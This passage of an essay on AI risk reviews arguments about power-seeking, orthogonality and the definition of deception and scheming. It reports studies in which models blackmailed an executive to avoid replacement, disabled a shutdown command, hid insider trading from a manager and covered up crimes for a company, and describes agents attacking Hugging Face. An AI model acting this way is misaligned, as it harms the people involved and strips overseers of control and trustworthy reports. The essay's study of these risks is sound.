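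Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power helps with nearly every goal. It is much less predictive in a world like ours, where many powerful parties keep one another in check and seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things. If the agent in the example could already expect 0.85 without trying to gain power, it would try only if the risk of failure were below about 6%. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals, since developers might succeed in giving them goals that make them averse to seeking power.

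His proofs require only dispositions, since a utility function only summarizes what an agent would choose. They would apply equally to an exact copy of the agent with no history. But a real machine has to detect which of its options would bring it money or keep it running, and this requires states with content. Taking power from people who resist probably also requires a lot of comprehension, though a system needs much less if people hand it the power.

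Heylighen objects that language models get their goals from their users and have no drive to survive, since they have no metabolism to maintain. This doesn't answer the argument, because a goal from a user is supposed to be enough to make survival useful. His better objection is that planning for every possibility would take too much computation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10^88 possible games, far too many to examine. The real world is even more complicated. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a machine would have to plan for termites, lightning and tree roots as well as people. Heylighen thinks language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible in the light of human writing, and that they absorb human values along the way. On his view, a model planning a paperclip factory would therefore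 never propose using human flesh as a raw material.

Heylighen is right that no machine can work out the best possible plan, but a system that seeks power only needs a plan that works well enough. Chess programs can't examine every possible game either, yet they beat every human player. It also doesn't seem safe to assume that learned values will rule out harmful steps. Heylighen mentions that a model might try to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, although he expects developers to be able to train such behaviour away.

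### Would a system clever enough to take over question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The premise about control concerns *general* intelligence, which resembles human intelligence and includes reflecting on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

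Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program is like the soldier, because it considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider actions outside the game and realise, for example, that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

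Sceptics can therefore reply to people who worry about AI that a system will either comprehend too little to take over or comprehend enough to see that its goal isn't worth pursuing.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad without accepting that it would be. Greater intelligence, for example, makes us less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If the system measures value only by games won, it will conclude that killing everyone has no negative value in itself.

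The same goes for reflection on goals. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can judge this only by how many paperclips each choice would produce. Changing its goal would usually produce fewer, so it usually wouldn't change. But if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy the machine unless it took up conservation, and offered to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return, the machine would agree to change.

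Häggström admits this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes a machine can have a fixed final goal. The reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system could discover and would then have to act on. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and thinks the remaining risk is serious.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that we wouldn't be safe even if moral judgement brought motivation with it, as a popular view holds. Some people can write excellent essays on ethics yet feel no inclination to do what is right. Philosophers who hold the view don't usually deny that such people exist, but say that they aren't making genuine moral judgements. On their view, a machine that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone would likewise be insincere, which Dung notes "is not comforting".

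I think Müller and Cannon are right that taking over would require broad comprehension, but they haven't shown that a system with such comprehension would have good motives. As Bales and colleagues point out, people have threatened whole populations without scrutinizing their own goals in this way. Müller and Cannon also accept that merely instrumental AI could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

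### Deception with and without intention

Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that the flashes attract. Biologists call this deception, although nobody thinks a firefly plans to give males a false belief.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, explain such cases with an etiological theory of function. On their definition, a state is deceptive if and only if:

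1. it has the function of causing misinformation in another system, or of keeping information from it; and
2. it succeeds in doing so.

They leave open how to define misinformation. By one measure, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a signal *m* carries log₂(P(*q* | *m*)/P(*q*)) bits of information about a possible situation *q*. Suppose the chance that a *Photinus* female is nearby is 10%, and a flash raises it to 80%. The flash then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits in favour of her being there. If the flash came from a *Photuris* female, those 3 bits are misinformation.

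Defining deception by function separates it from error. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a branch for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the others without deceiving them, since such calls exist because they usually warned of real predators. Some low-ranking capuchins also give the call when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. These false calls are deceptive if their function is to mislead. Artiga and Paternotte don't require the deceiver to benefit or the victim to lose, since white lies are deception too. When a person lies, the function of the words comes from the speaker's intention, so intentional deception is a special case of the theory. A later paper, *Deception as mimicry*, extends the theory and argues that game-theoretic analyses focus too much on signals.

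Other definitions of deception require intention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the usual philosophical account, on which deception involves causing a false belief with some kind of intention or goal. This excludes honest mistakes, jokes and fiction. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues, on which S deceives T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T falsely believes the claim, and S doesn't believe it. The paper calls this definition functional because researchers can apply it to behaviour. But they can do so only if "intentionally" and "believe" also describe behaviour, for example if not believing a claim just means not acting as though it were true.

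*AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out and looks at effects. On its definition, an AI system deceives if its signals systematically cause false beliefs that change what the receiver does in the system's favour. The table applies the three approaches to some cases:

| Case | Function | Effects | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a common misconception from its training data | no | no | no |
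| A chatbot flatters users because training rewarded answers that misled the judges | yes | yes | not necessarily |
| An agent trades on an insider tip and hides this from its manager | yes, if its plan gives the false report that function | yes | yes, if it has intentions |
| An exact copy of that agent, formed by chance, does the same | no, without any relevant history | yes | the same as for the original |

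*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes the experiment behind the third case. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using the tip and would give the manager another explanation.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the opposite view to *AI Deception*. It says that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone, so the case for worrying about deception is "intrinsically intentional". The paper attributes beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, which requires no consciousness, so its argument doesn't support Searle. It also notes that a language model's beliefs are hard to identify, because a change in the prompt easily alters them and the model may treat a description as a role to play.

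Defining deception by its effects seems good enough for classifying harms, since the manager is equally misinformed in the last two cases of the table. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that such definitions are useful for this purpose but finds them too coarse to explain why a model deceives. That explanation matters for stopping the deception, because better data may correct a model's misconception, but an agent that hides its trades may respond to closer checks by hiding them better.

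Researchers call this more strategic behaviour scheming, which Summerfield and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want the system to have. Scheming requires more than ordinary deception like that of a sea dragon, which looks like seaweed whoever is watching. A scheming system has to track what its overseers can see and change its behaviour accordingly, so it needs states about them. It probably also needs considerable comprehension to stay hidden when they try something new.

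### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study by Lynch and colleagues that tested whether AI agents would act against the companies using them. In the best-known test, a model managed email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it at 5 p.m. that day with a model that had different goals. Other emails showed that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information.

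Over many runs of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never tried blackmail. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

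Each model had to connect facts from separate emails and recognize that one gave it leverage over the person mentioned in the other. This is some evidence of comprehension, though the researchers had placed the facts where any careful reader would connect them, and it is not evidence for or against consciousness.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on scheming resembles attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she saw a swan she signed "water bird". Such anecdotes excited researchers, but they rarely checked how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for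 an orange. He may simply have learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming rely too much on anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions, don't clearly define what would count as scheming, and describe models in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. One example is the assumption that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is thinking. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, but the models mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases.

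Some of these complaints apply less to the blackmail study, because it reports rates and includes a control. But the scenario was artificial, and a model trained on many thrillers might blackmail the executive because that is how such a story usually continues. The researchers tried to test whether the models believed the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This is evidence against its only playing along with a test, but it relies on the model's written reasoning, which Summerfield and colleagues tell us not to trust.

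The danger is often the same whichever description is right. An executive who receives a blackmail note has the same problem whether the model was scheming or continuing a story. Summerfield and colleagues also mention an experiment in which models sometimes disabled a shutdown command so that they could finish a set of maths problems, even when researchers had told them not to. The models may only have learned that finishing tasks earns rewards, but the operator still can't turn them off. The explanation matters more for predicting what models will do in other situations, because a habit of finishing tasks and a strategy of avoiding shutdown would lead to different behaviour once the task was done.

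Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. They distinguish a system's *propensity* to do something from its *capability* to do it. The blackmail study mainly measures propensity. A model may readily try to blackmail someone but be unable to carry out a plan against people who are watching for it.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that most such studies test whether agents will act against their company. It instead tests what agents do when the company's interests conflict with the law, and finds agents that cover up fraud and violent crime on the company's behalf. These agents are dangerous because they are loyal to the company, so checking only for disobedience would miss the problem.

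AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that agents can pursue a harmful goal together outside a test, whatever we decide about their mental states. Levine notes that investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning about how to carry out the hack. He also warns that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which will make similar cases harder to investigate.

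### People who misuse AI

Searle never denied that people could do great harm with computers. In cases of misuse, a person has the motive and uses the system's abilities to act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the system may be working exactly as its designers intended, and that it can do severe harm with very little autonomy. Heylighen gives the example of a user who asks for bomb-making instructions or help finding a security flaw.

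To help someone cause harm, a system needs only a disposition to produce output that works. A printed manual can help someone build a bomb without understanding explosives. But a system that understands the subject can also work out why a particular attempt failed, which makes it more useful than a manual to a person who lacks that understanding. Understanding can also prevent misuse, since a security expert and a burglar may ask the same question, and a system needs some grasp of the context to tell them apart.

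Misuse can also lead to the other kinds of danger. Once a criminal gives an agent a goal, the agent may take steps the criminal never thought of. Bales and colleagues add that someone could deliberately tell an AI system to seek power. The argument about power would then not depend on the claim that power helps with most goals.

### How comprehension changes the size of the danger

The table lists the least that each step seems to require of the system. None of them requires consciousness.

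| Threat model | Step | Least it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified objective | The objective omits something important | nothing |
| Badly specified objective | The system achieves the objective well | dispositions |
| Badly specified objective | Its success does damage before anyone stops it | nothing more |
| Power-seeking | The system pursues an outcome over many steps | dispositions, and usually content |
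| Power-seeking | More power would help it | nothing |
| Power-seeking | It detects and takes chances to gain power | content |
| Power-seeking | It gains power although people resist | probably considerable comprehension |
| Power-seeking | People hand power to it | nothing more |
| Deception | Its output misleads people in a harmful way | dispositions |
| Scheming | It hides its aims from the people checking it | content about those people |
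| Scheming | It stays hidden when they change their methods | probably considerable comprehension |
| Misuse | A person wants to do harm | nothing |
| Misuse | The system gives working help | dispositions |
| Misuse | It solves problems that the person can't | some comprehension |

An AI system needs comprehension mostly for the steps in which it has to deal with people who are trying to stop it. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that measures of general intelligence miss this ability. It proposes measuring how much influence an agent can exert in environments that contain other agents, and calls an AI system dangerous if it can exert a lot of influence and its relations with the other agents might give it an incentive to harm them. A program could be very good at mathematics but score badly on this measure because it can't predict how a suspicious engineer will react.

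A modest improvement in comprehension could make a large difference to the chance that a long plan succeeds. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which depends on predicting what somebody will do, and a single failure ruins it. If the system gets each step right 90% of the time, the plan has about a 35% chance of working (0.9^10). At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%. Real steps aren't independent, and a system might recover from a mistake or have thousands of copies try the same thing, so these figures are only illustrative.

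The sceptics have a point when they say that current systems don't fully understand people. If that is true, attempts by these systems to take power are more likely to fail, and to fail in ways that people notice. This lack of understanding is much less reassuring about the other threats. The trading program at Knight Capital understood nothing about people, and it still did enormous damage before anyone stopped it.
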